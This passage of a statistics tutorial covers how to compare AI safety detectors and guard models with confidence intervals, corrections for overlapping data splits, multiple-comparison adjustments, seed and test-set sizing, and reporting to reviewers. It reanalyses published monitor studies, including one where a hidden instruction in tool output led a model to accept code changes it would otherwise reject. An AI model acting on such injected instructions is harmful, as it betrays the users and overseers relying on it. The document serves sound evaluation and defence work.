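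| Shorter or longer pretraining, RTE text task | 5 | +0.0404 | −0.0134 to +0.0943 | Undecided |

On MNLI, one learning rate is almost certainly better, but by too little to matter at this margin. The SST-2 interval misses the margin by only 0.0001, so the conclusion there could easily change with another run.

### Twenty-four lifts from one study

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals for 24 lifts, and three of those intervals include zero. The detectors are small adapters added to the monitored model. They switch on after a conversation ends and make predictions from the model's stored internal computations. One task is to predict whether a user's hint changed the model's answer to a moral question. The other is to predict whether an instruction hidden in a tool's output made the model accept a code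 change it would otherwise have rejected.

The study tests whether a detector needs the computations from the original conversation. For each model and task, it compares a detector that uses those computations with four baselines. Three baselines each use computations from a different altered copy of the conversation, in which the researchers paraphrased the text, packed the whole conversation into a single message, or added a system prompt. The fourth uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative. The lift is the original detector's AUROC minus a baseline's AUROC. With four monitored models for the hint task and two for the code task, there are 24 comparisons.

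Oldfield and colleagues trained every detector with five seeds, each of which also reshuffled the data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They calculated ordinary paired t-intervals from the five lifts. The table shows the three intervals that include zero and four others. The last column is recalculated from their rounded figures, as explained below.

| Task and model | Baseline | Lift | Published 95% interval | Recalculated for overlapping splits |
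|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, Gemma-4-12B | Single message | +0.0044 | −0.0015 to +0.0103 | −0.0031 to +0.0119 |
| Hint, Gemma-4-12B | System prompt | +0.0045 | −0.0034 to +0.0125 | −0.0056 to +0.0146 |
| Code, Gemma-4-12B | Answer preference | −0.0237 | −0.0584 to +0.0111 | −0.0680 to +0.0206 |
| Code, Gemma-4-12B | System prompt | +0.0094 | +0.0003 to +0.0185 | −0.0022 to +0.0210 |
| Code, Gemma-4-12B | Paraphrase | +0.0221 | +0.0027 to +0.0415 | −0.0026 to +0.0468 |
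| Code, Qwen3-14B | System prompt | +0.0106 | +0.0023 to +0.0190 | 0.0000 to +0.0212 |
| Hint, Qwen3-32B | Single message | +0.0136 | +0.0085 to +0.0186 | +0.0072 to +0.0200 |

Oldfield and colleagues correctly conclude that the three comparisons whose intervals include zero don't establish a consistent advantage in either direction. But the intervals differ in what they rule out. The published interval in the first row excludes any lift above about 0.01 and any loss above 0.0015. An operator who needs a lift of at least 0.02 could reject the original-computation detector on this evidence. The interval in the third row allows anything from a loss of almost 0.06 to a lift of 0.01. Oldfield and colleagues suspect that the detector did poorly there because this setting had less than half as much data as any other.

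### Allowing for the reshuffled splits

The published intervals were calculated as if the five runs were independent, but all five draw on the same pool of examples, so Nadeau and Bengio's overlapping-split correction from the previous section applies. The correction replaces the factor 1/5 in the variance of the average with 1/5 + 10/80, raising that factor from 0.200 to 0.325. This makes each interval √(0.325/0.200), or 1.27, times as wide.

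For the lift of +0.0094, the margin of error grows from 0.0091 to 0.0116, so the interval becomes −0.0022 to +0.0210, which now includes zero.

This recalculation assumes that the five splits are random draws from one pool and that the lifts are roughly normal. It approximates the correlation between runs from the relative sizes of the test and training sets, without counting the validation data as training data. The validation data determine which checkpoint is kept, so they could also be counted as training data. The interval would then be −0.0019 to +0.0207, which also includes zero.

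Of the 24 recalculated intervals, 18 lie above zero, five include it, and one ends too close to zero to classify from the rounded figures. The general finding of a small advantage for the original computations still holds, but the evidence for it on Gemma-4-12B is weaker than the published intervals suggest.

The correction also makes equivalence harder to show. With a margin of 0.01, the +0.0044 lift passes both one-sided tests on the published figures, since its 90% interval runs from −0.0001 to +0.0089. After the correction, the interval runs from −0.0014 to +0.0102, which exceeds the margin, so the result changes from equivalent to undecided.

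The correction can matter even more when there are many splits. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 50 differences from repeated cross-validation average 0.025. The ordinary paired test gives p = 0.00006, while the corrected test gives p = 0.09.

Researchers disagree about whether the correction is too strict. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) calls it conservative. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows that, in one setting, the correction overstates the variance with few folds and understates it with many. *Beyond Differences* (2026) estimates the correlation differently. It treats all variation that doesn't come from the test draw as shared, in proportion to how much the training sets overlap. Any two of Oldfield and colleagues' training sets share about 80% of their examples,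 so this method would widen their intervals further unless nearly all the variation came from the test draw.

### Comparing separate intervals

Two detectors' intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero, so overlap doesn't mean there is no difference. This is true even for independent results. If both averages have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77 standard errors apart.

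Treating overlapping intervals as evidence of no difference is often a worse mistake when the data are paired. In the hint task on Gemma-4-31B, Oldfield and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.97 with the original computations and 0.96 with the added system prompt, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Separate intervals would run from roughly 0.96 to 0.98 and from 0.95 to 0.97, so they overlap. But the paired lift is +0.0116, with a published interval from +0.0082 to +0.0151. The corrected interval, from +0.0072 to +0.0160, is also well above zero.

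### "It works on one model but not on the other"

Another mistake is to treat a significant lift in one setting and a non-significant lift in another as evidence that the settings differ. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern pointed out this error in 2006.

In the hint task, the lift over the single-message baseline is +0.0106 on Qwen3-14B, with a published interval that excludes zero, and +0.0044 on Gemma-4-12B, with an interval that includes zero. Whether the original computations help on Qwen but not on Gemma depends on the difference between the two lifts, which is 0.0062. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval for this difference is about −0.001 to +0.013, which includes zero even before the correction for overlapping splits. The data are therefore consistent with the same lift on both models.

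### Counting the seeds that improved

A win on all five seeds doesn't establish a true lift. As with the Wilcoxon test, five independent runs with no true lift would all have the same sign 6% of the time. With overlapping splits and the correlation assumed in the correction above, the figure is about 11%.

Counting signs also ignores the size of the differences. Lifts of +0.001, +0.002, +0.001, +0.003 and −0.015 give four wins out of five, but their average is negative. An operator who retrains the detector regularly would care about the one bad run. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) makes the same criticism of its authors' earlier work, which reported only the probabilities of a positive and a negative difference.

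### Many comparisons at once

If 24 independent comparisons all had a true lift of zero, about one of their 95% intervals would still exclude zero on average. The chance of at least one false result would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. A researcher who tests a detector on many datasets, models and metrics and reports only the significant lifts will therefore usually find some to report, even if the detector has no real advantage.

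The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons. With 24 comparisons and five runs each, the multiplier for the standard error rises from 2.776 to about 7.1. In another recalculation from Oldfield and colleagues' published figures, 14 of the 24 intervals still exclude zero after this correction, and 12 do when the overlapping-split correction is also applied. Most of those 12 are for comparisons with the paraphrase or answer-preference baselines, where the lifts are large. Of the 12 intervals for comparisons with the single-message and system-prompt baselines, only three still exclude zero after both corrections.

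Holm's procedure gives the same protection and is never stricter. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* uses it with the overlapping-split correction for 20 tests.

Such a correction isn't needed when the claim is that the candidate is better in *every* setting. Each interval then has to exclude zero, and requiring all of them to do so already guards against a lucky result. Knopov and Shvai make the corresponding point about a claim that all the methods in a set are equivalent. A single average lift that the researcher named in advance as the main result doesn't need a correction either.

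The largest of several lifts also tends to be an overestimate. In their abstract, Oldfield and colleagues report an advantage of up to 0.014 AUROC over the strongest altered-copy baseline. That is the best result from six combinations of model and task, and the average over the six is about 0.010.

### The case against asking about zero

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that researchers should stop testing whether a difference is zero. No two classifiers are exactly equal, so a large enough experiment will always find a difference, however trivial. A small experiment may miss an important difference. The test's result therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference.

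A comparison of two simple classifiers on a medical dataset illustrates this. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 results from repeated cross-validation, which is not significant, but 0.048 with all 100. The difference in accuracy was under one point in both cases. Similarly, correcting for overlapping splits raises the p-value of the +0.0094 lift from about 0.046 to 0.088. The lift is then no longer significant, but the evidence for it was already weak before the correction.

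Benavoli and colleagues prefer a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior (how plausible each possible lift was beforehand) to give the probability that the lift falls in a given range. They treat two classifiers as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, and draw a conclusion only when its probability exceeds 95%. They compared ten pairs of classifiers on 54 datasets.

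| Ordinary corrected test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

More than a quarter of the significant differences were not clearly large enough to matter. Only about a fifth of the non-significant results were good evidence of equivalence.

With the prior they use, which favours no particular lift, the probabilities come from the same t distribution as the corrected interval. For the +0.0094 lift, the probability is 96% that the lift is positive but only 45% that it exceeds 0.01. An operator learns more from these figures than from the fact that the interval includes zero, but they still rely on five runs and on the assumptions behind the correction. The prior is also open to dispute because it treats AUROC lifts of 0.3 and 0.003 as equally plausible. If earlier detectors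 of this kind had shown only tiny gains, a more sceptical prior would lower both probabilities.

### Why a deployment decision still needs a rule

Greenland and colleagues warn against basing a decision solely on a statistical test, and a paper can report the interval without giving a verdict. But an operator has to choose which detector to run tomorrow. Staying undecided in practice means keeping the baseline, which is the wrong choice if the candidate is much better.

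The rule should therefore reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose an operator considers it three times as bad to adopt a candidate whose lift is below the useful minimum as to reject one whose lift is above it. Adopting the candidate is then the better choice only if the probability of a useful lift exceeds 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The detector with the +0.0094 lift has a probability of 45%, so it would not qualify. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%, and the detector would still narrowly miss it.

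An operator who prefers intervals can set a similar rule. For a candidate that costs more than the baseline, the rule might require the whole interval to lie above the smallest useful lift. For a cheaper candidate, it might only require the interval to exclude losses larger than the operator would tolerate. Further runs are worthwhile when the interval still includes lifts that would change the decision.

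## How many seeds and test items are enough?

The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how much the lift varies between runs and how small a lift the researcher wants to detect. In the five-run example, the lifts had a standard deviation of 0.0108. With that much variation, detecting a true lift of 0.0096 takes about 12 paired seeds, and detecting a lift of 0.005 takes nearly 40. More seeds can't make up for a small test set. A false-positive rate of 1% measured on 1,000 benign items has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, no matter how many seeds the researcher runs.

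### Calculating the number of seeds

A 95% interval lies above zero if the observed lift is more than 1.96 standard errors. The observed lift varies around the true one, and in 80% of repeated experiments it is higher than the true lift minus 0.84 standard errors. The interval therefore has an 80% chance of excluding zero if the true lift is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Statisticians call this chance the power of the experiment. The standard error is the standard deviation of the lifts divided by the square root of the number of runs, so

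paired seeds needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the lift / target lift²

For a lift of 0.0096, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0108² / 0.0096² = 9.9 runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, rounds the 7.85 to 8. Rounding 9.9 up to 10 and adding two runs as a rough allowance for the larger t multiplier gives 12. Five runs would detect a lift of this size only about a third of the time.

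Without pairing, each detector would need about 31 runs instead of 12.

Solving for the lift instead gives the minimum detectable lift, which is the smallest lift an experiment would detect 80% of the time. These values assume a deviation of 0.0108 and account for the t multiplier.

| Paired seeds | Minimum detectable lift |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.007 |
| 40 | 0.005 |

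A study should use enough seeds to detect the smallest lift worth having, not the lift seen in a pilot, which may be high or low by luck. The number needed depends on the distance between the true lift and the value that the interval has to exclude. If an operator wants the whole interval above 0.01 and the true lift is 0.015, that distance is 0.005 and the comparison needs nearly 40 seeds. Showing equivalence within a margin of 0.01 takes about 12 seeds if the true lift is zero, but about 31 if it is 0.005.

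Shire and Kim's extra training prompts cut DistilBERT's false-positive rate on public prompts by 7.1 points, but the reduction was uncertain with only five seeds. If the true reduction is that large, the same calculation shows that about 13 seeds would give an 80% chance of confirming it. Confirming ARBITER's lead of 0.08 F1 points over GuardReasoner-8B would take about 51 runs, even if GuardReasoner-8B's published score were exact. Few operators would care about a lead that small, so the runs would not be worth doing.

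A sample large enough to estimate the average lift can still be too small to rule out occasional bad runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in language models, notes that zero successes in eight training runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%. Likewise, if none of eight detectors has an unusable false-positive rate on legal text, more than a third of future detectors could still have one.

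### How far to trust a pilot

The formula needs the variance of the lift, which is usually estimated from a few pilot runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, describe the method for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. They ran two algorithms five times each on a simulated running task. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. They calculated that five runs of each would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and ten runs 19% of the time. With ten runs each, they found a clear difference (p = 0.0037). Their power calculation is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would need about 13 runs of each algorithm.

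Colas and colleagues also give an example in which a comparison needs 17 runs, but a five-run pilot that underestimates the standard deviation by 40% would lead researchers to plan only 7. A pilot can also overestimate the deviation. For the deviation of 0.0108, estimated from five runs, the 95% interval extends from 0.0065 to 0.031. Detecting a lift of 0.0096 would take 6 seeds at the low end of that interval and 84 at the high end. With three pilot runs, the uncertainty is much greater.

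Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula gives. Krishnamachari suggests a pilot of about 10. Many guard-model projects cannot run even five, so a practical compromise is to plan with a larger standard deviation than the pilot estimates. If results are normally distributed, there is an 80% chance that the true standard deviation is less than 1.56 times the estimate from five runs. Using 1.56 × 0.0108 as the standard deviation raises the number of seeds required from 12 to about 26.

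### How many test items

The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *N* independent items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). A 1% false-positive rate measured on 1,000 benign items is based on only about ten false alarms, and its standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or 0.31 percentage points.

| Measured false-positive rate | Benign items | False alarms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
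| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |

Retraining produces another detector whose false-positive rate is just as uncertain. Averaging over many runs helps somewhat if the runs flag different items. Suppose that 2% of benign items each have a 50% chance of being flagged in any run, and the rest are never flagged. The average rate is still 1%, and its standard error can't fall below 0.22 points, however many runs are averaged. The threshold adds its own error. If the researcher sets it to flag ten of 1,000 benign validation items, the true false-positive rate will typically differ from 1% by 0.3 points.

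*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) calls a similar problem "the 2,000-prompt illusion". Its pilot had 2,000 prompts per condition, but the analysis used only the highest-scoring 5%, or 100 results, when it needed 1,570.

If a detector raises no false alarms on *N* benign items, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives this formula for harmful events. Ruling out a rate of 1% this way takes 299 benign items, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. But a single false alarm pushes the limit above the target, and a detector with a true rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of raising none on 299 items. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper from another field on the size of evaluation sets, allows for this risk. It requires 720 items to show that an error rate is below 1%, assuming that the true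 rate is 0.2%.

True-positive rates need many items too. At a rate of 80%, 200 harmful items give a standard error of 2.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 5.5 points either way. For a lift between two trained detectors, the items on which they disagree determine the precision:

items needed ≈ 7.85 × (share of items with different verdicts − lift²) / lift²

In the first section's example, the detectors disagreed on 13% of 200 harmful items, and the lift was 5 points. Detecting such a lift reliably would take about 400 items. A 2-point lift with the same disagreement rate would take about 2,500, and a 1-point lift about 10,000.

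The disagreement is unknown before a pilot, but Wang found that the variance of the paired difference between two language models is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of them. By this rule, detecting a 5-point lift at a true-positive rate of 80% takes about 500 items. Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so a pilot with the actual detectors is a better guide. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do this kind of calculation and simulate cases where the same items are hard for both models.

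The limit also applies to the five-run example. With 1,000 harmful items and the variances given earlier, the choice of items alone contributes a standard error of 0.0035. Even with unlimited seeds, the minimum detectable lift on new items of the same kind is 2.80 × 0.0035, or 0.0097. A true lift of 0.0096 falls just below this minimum. With 2,000 items, about 20 seeds would be enough to detect it.

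### Near-duplicate prompts

These item counts assume that the items are independent. Many attack datasets contain groups of prompts made from one template, and a detector that misses one of them will often miss the others. If each group has *m* prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of items = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose 200 harmful prompts come from 40 templates with five variants each. If a detector's verdicts on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 prompts give only as much information as about 67 independent prompts, and the standard error of an 80% true-positive rate rises from 2.8 percentage points to 4.9. If the correlation is 1, they give only as much as 40. For a lift, the relevant correlation is between variants' differences in verdict from one detector to the other, and this correlation may be lower.

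Miller measured the effect on ordinary language-model tests. One of them, MGSM, has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each question as a group made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 items carried as much information as about 700 independent ones. The factor was 3.05 for a reading test with many questions about each passage but only 1.10 for another, so group size alone isn't enough to predict the loss of information.

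New templates add more information than new variants of old ones, so a researcher should count templates when planning the test set.

### Evidence from two other fields

No study of safety classifiers seems to have measured how many seeds and test items typical comparisons need, but two studies from other fields show how widely the answer can vary. The first, *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022), is about recognizing inputs from categories absent from the training data. It evaluated five methods on image datasets with 1,000 simulations each. Every simulation drew a new split between familiar and unfamiliar categories and trained a new network.

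Papers in that field typically average up to five simulations. When Kirchheim and colleagues repeatedly drew five of their 1,000 results per method, three methods each had a substantial chance of coming first. Five or fewer simulations were enough to show a significant AUROC difference for only six pairs of methods, and for several pairs even 1,000 were too few. These counts are hard to apply to safety classifiers, because changing the categories is a bigger change than using a different training seed. The counts also depend on when each test first became significant, which can happen by chance.

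The second study is an audit of a reinforcement-learning result from October 2026. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents with and without memory to find an object on small maps, using 30 paired seeds and 64 test maps. On those maps, detecting a 10-point difference in success rate takes 11 seeds, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 43. Testing every agent three times instead of once only reduces the number of seeds needed for a 5-point difference from 43 to 36, because most of the variation comes from training.

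When a claim covers new maps, the choice of maps adds variation, as the choice of test items does for a detector. Estimating the difference to within 5 points takes 21 seeds on the fixed maps but 178 if the claim covers new ones. Reveron-Fonseca concludes that such claims need "more test maps, not more seeds". By the same formula, doubling the number of maps to 128 would reduce the number of seeds needed from 178 to fewer than 40.

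### Dividing a fixed budget

A researcher with a limited budget can divide it as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the metric and the smallest lift worth having.
2. Run a pilot with several paired seeds, and save every verdict on every test item.
3. Estimate the seed, item and interaction variances from the table of differences between the detectors' verdicts.
4. Calculate how much each affordable purchase would reduce the standard error. Usually, the largest term is the one to reduce.
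5. Fix the number of runs and items, and the rule for excluding failed runs. Then run the experiment.

In the third step, the researcher subtracts each run's average and each item's average from the table. The remaining variance is the interaction variance. To estimate the seed variance, the researcher divides the interaction variance by the number of items and subtracts the result from the variance of the run averages. The same calculation gives the item variance, using the number of runs and the variance of the item averages instead. Researchers usually set negative estimates to zero.

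Suppose the five-run example was the pilot, a pair of training runs costs $50, and writing and labelling a harmful item costs $2. The table shows what another $1,000 would buy. The three variance terms are in millionths.

| Purchase | Seed term | Item term | Interaction term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.2 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0.0059 |
| 500 items | 17.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.0054 |
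| 20 pairs of runs | 3.4 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 0.0041 |
| 14 pairs of runs and 150 items | 4.5 | 10.4 | 1.4 | 0.0040 |

Spending everything on runs is almost as good as the best mixture, so the split doesn't have to be exact. Either way, the item term is then by far the largest, so any further money should go mainly to items. The best split would change if labelling were much more expensive or if the detector were a guard model that costs thousands of dollars to train.

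The researcher can include the pilot runs in the final analysis if only the pilot's variances determined the sample size. Choosing the sample size because the pilot's lift looked promising would bias the result. Krishnamachari also advises reporting how many runs failed and never excluding a run because of its score. Operators need to know if a training method fails in one run out of ten.

### Adding seeds until the interval excludes zero

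Suppose the true lift is zero, and a researcher computes a 95% interval after 5 runs. If the interval includes zero, they add 5 more runs and check again, up to 20 runs. Each check has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero, and the chance that at least one of the four does so is about 13%. It would be 19% if the checks were independent, but they share data. With no limit on the number of runs, the interval would eventually exclude zero even though the detectors are equally good.

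Stopping this way also exaggerates real lifts. With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.0108, the interval excludes zero only if the average lift is above 0.013. If the true lift is 0.0096, a researcher who stops after five runs because the result is significant will overestimate it.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that flexibility in collecting and analysing data greatly raises the false-positive rate. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns about the same flexibility in comparisons of statistical methods. It also points out that a larger study rerun from the same starting seed isn't an independent check, because it reproduces the earlier results and only adds new ones at the end.

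The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance. A researcher who wants to stop early can plan a few checks and use a stricter threshold at each. With four checks, a 98.75% interval at each keeps the total error rate at or below 5%. Another option is to stop when the interval is narrow enough, wherever it lies. This rule doesn't favour either detector, though with few runs the final interval may be slightly too narrow.

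Confidence sequences allow unlimited checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes them as intervals that are valid at every sample size simultaneously. The price is width. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version for scores between 0 and 1, with a margin of

√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2*n*)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²*n*²)

After 1,000 items, this interval's margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an ordinary interval around a 1% false-positive rate. After five runs, it is 86 points. Tighter versions exist, but this one is too wide to be useful with only a few seeds.

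### When only one training run is affordable

If the budget allows only one training run, the results support a claim about that trained detector only, so the rest of the budget should go to test items.

A smaller version of the detector can give some idea of how much retraining would change the lift. Suppose five paired runs with a smaller base model give lifts with a standard deviation of 0.0108. If the full-size detector varies as much, its single lift has a margin of 2.776 × 0.0108, or about 0.03. A lift of 0.08 would then be convincing, but one of 0.02 would not. The assumption is hard to check because a larger model may vary more or less than a small one.

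Checkpoints from one training run can't replace runs with different seeds. In a coding test, Wang averaged results over five consecutive checkpoints of each of two models, which raised the difference between the models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Averaging reduces the noise in measuring those two training runs, but it can't show how another run would turn out, because each model's checkpoints share the same initialization and data order.

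### When a detector has no training seed

With a prompted classifier, the researcher can repeat the verdicts instead of the training. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable difference shows how much this can help:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ²_A/*K* + σ²_B/*K*) / *N*)

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference across items, σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances of each model's answers to the same item, and *K* is the number of answers per item. In Miller's example with 198 items, raising *K* from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

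When a classifier's verdict is a single word, the researcher can avoid sampling noise by using the probability of that word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the classifier and can turn variation between repeated answers to the same item into variation between items. In one of his examples, it triples the variation between items, which repeated answers can't remove.

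A researcher can estimate the sampling noise by computing the variance of the repeated verdicts for each item and then averaging over items. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five reruns, comparing total scores between reruns gave an estimate with about 500 times as much variance. The item-by-item method relies on the classifier sampling each verdict independently, so it doesn't work for training seeds, which affect the verdicts on all items together.

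If the claim is about prompting as a method, the wording of the instruction takes the place of the seed. The researcher can write several instructions in advance, run each on the same items, and use the spread of the lifts in the formula for paired seeds. For a logistic regression with a deterministic solver, the researcher has to change the training examples, ideally by collecting new ones, to learn how the lift varies.

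## How should robustness be presented to reviewers?

To recompute the interval for the lift, reviewers need to know the result of every run for both detectors, what changed between runs, and how the researchers chose the runs they report. Two recent guard-model papers report deviations over three training seeds, but only for their own detectors, so readers can't tell how much of a one- or two-point lift could come from chance in the baseline's training. The standard conference checklists don't require more than these papers report.

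### What the conference checklists require

NeurIPS asks authors whether they report error bars. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes the 2023 question, which gives variation over random seeds as an example. In 2024, NeurIPS added that authors should state which sources of variability the error bars capture. The 2024 guidelines also ask how authors calculated them and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. Recht considers the question about repeated runs reasonable but objects to the growing list of statistical rules.

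Authors may answer "no" to the question about error bars if they explain why. According to *paper information checklist*, a copy of the NeurIPS instructions, it is acceptable to say that error bars would take too much compute. Even then, a single run supports only a claim about one trained detector. Lack of space isn't a good reason to omit a full table of runs, because it can go in a technical appendix, which NeurIPS doesn't count towards the nine-page limit for 2026.

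Authors submitting to conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) complete the Responsible NLP Research Checklist. They state whether they report descriptive statistics such as error bars, and whether readers can tell if a result is a maximum, a mean or a single run. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the completed checklist would appear with each accepted paper from EMNLP 2025 onwards. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

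Neither conference sets a minimum number of runs, and neither question is specifically about the difference between two methods, so authors can truthfully answer "yes" just by reporting a deviation for their own detector's score. NAACL's older *Reproducibility Checklist* was stricter in one respect because it required authors to report the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

In a 2022 opinion piece, *We Need to Talk about Random Seeds*, Steven Bethard examined 85 papers from the ACL's archive. More than half used seeds in ways he considers risky, such as fixing a single seed to make results replicable. He also objects to comparing methods by scores from runs that differ only in the seed, so five seeds with everything else fixed would not satisfy him. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) covers far more papers, including the 3,666 submissions to EMNLP 2020, but it analyses authors' own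 checklist answers, which can't show whether the authors used seeds well.

### Why the candidate's deviation is not enough

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe LR-GUARD, a faster successor to their guard model ARBITER. LR-GUARD learns to replace ARBITER's written reasoning with 32 special tokens that it processes in one step, which makes it 19 times as fast as ARBITER when handling one prompt at a time.

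Islam and colleagues trained LR-GUARD with seeds 32, 42 and 52 on each of three datasets, and the standard deviations of F1 for prompt classification range from 0.15 to 1.05 points. They took most of the rival models' scores from their ARBITER paper instead of retraining those models. They report no standard deviations for the rivals and no confidence interval or significance test for any lift.

If the two methods' runs are independent, the standard error of the lift is

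√(candidate's deviation² / candidate's runs + baseline's deviation² / baseline's runs)

This formula also needs the baseline's deviation, which is available elsewhere for two of LR-GUARD's baselines. The ARBITER paper reports deviations over the same three seeds. Islam and colleagues also compare LR-GUARD with LatentGuard, which appears to be an earlier name for REALGUARD. The two have the same authors, and all six scores listed for LatentGuard match REALGUARD's. Deviations are available for those REALGUARD scores. The table uses the deviations for both baselines to calculate intervals. All figures are in points of F1.

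| LR-GUARD trained and tested on | Rival | Lift | LR-GUARD's deviation | Rival's deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | ARBITER | +1.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | +0.5 to +2.3 |
| WildGuardMix | ARBITER | −0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.7 to +0.2 |
| ToxicChat | REALGUARD, 8 billion parameters | +2.51 | 0.42 | 1.70 | −1.4 to +6.4 |

The largest lift is the least certain. Treating REALGUARD's score as fixed would give an interval of about +1.5 to +3.6 for the last row, but including the score's variation extends the interval well below zero. The calculation assumes that both papers used the same ToxicChat test prompts.

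Even these intervals may not cover every source of variation. For each dataset, the three LR-GUARD runs seem to have learned from the same trained ARBITER model. Repeating the whole method would also mean training a new ARBITER, which could add variation. The intervals also treat the test prompts as fixed.

Islam and colleagues report false-positive rates for seed 32 alone, including a rate of 40.1% on the AEGIS2.0 test set for the version trained on WildGuardMix. They give deviations for F1 but not for false-positive rates, which probably need repeated runs more, because the results for TRACE and PIDS-Bench showed that they can vary much more between seeds than F1 does.

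### An interval against one fixed checkpoint

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *REALGUARD* and report an interval for the lift. REALGUARD also replaces written reasoning with hidden vectors. They trained it from the released checkpoints of an earlier guard model, GuardReasoner, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. They used three seeds for each size and averaged F1 over the tasks of recognizing harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals.

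They compared the three results for each size with the score of the matching GuardReasoner checkpoint.

| Parameters | REALGUARD's mean F1 | Lift over GuardReasoner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 82.88 ± 0.17 | +1.21 | 0.80 to 1.62 |
| 3 billion | 84.28 ± 0.20 | +1.76 | 1.28 to 2.25 |
| 8 billion | 84.91 ± 0.12 | +0.96 | 0.67 to 1.25 |

Liu and colleagues state that they treat each GuardReasoner score as a fixed reference. The intervals therefore support the claim that, on these test sets, training REALGUARD again would probably give a model that beats the released GuardReasoner checkpoint. The intervals don't show how REALGUARD would compare with a newly trained GuardReasoner.

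Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the deviation. For the largest model, the three tasks have deviations of 0.71, 0.17 and 0.33. If the tasks varied independently, their average would have a deviation of about 0.27, more than twice the reported 0.12. Using 0.27 would widen the interval to about 0.3–1.6, which still excludes zero.

A comparison of the training methods also has to allow for REALGUARD having had more training than GuardReasoner. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by training GuardReasoner further with written reasoning. For the smallest model, this raised F1 from 81.67 to 82.04, while the REALGUARD run used in that comparison reached 82.69. Extra training alone could account for about a third of that run's gain. For the largest model, the control scored lower than the original GuardReasoner, so extra training doesn't explain the gain there.

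These comparisons use one "representative" run for each variant, so they have no seed-level intervals. Removing REALGUARD's gradual training schedule lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's F1 by 0.38 points. If both variants have a standard deviation of 0.20, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the drop could easily be noise. The same change lowered the largest model's F1 by 1.05 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

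### A results table for one lift

The table below shows what reviewers need for the report's invented five-run example. Entries marked † are further invented values.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detectors | Two small neural-network probes that read the same layer† |
| Metric | True-positive rate |
| Threshold rule | Set in each run on validation data, for a false-positive rate of 1% |
| False-positive rate on test items | Baseline 1.1%, candidate 1.0%, averaged over runs† |
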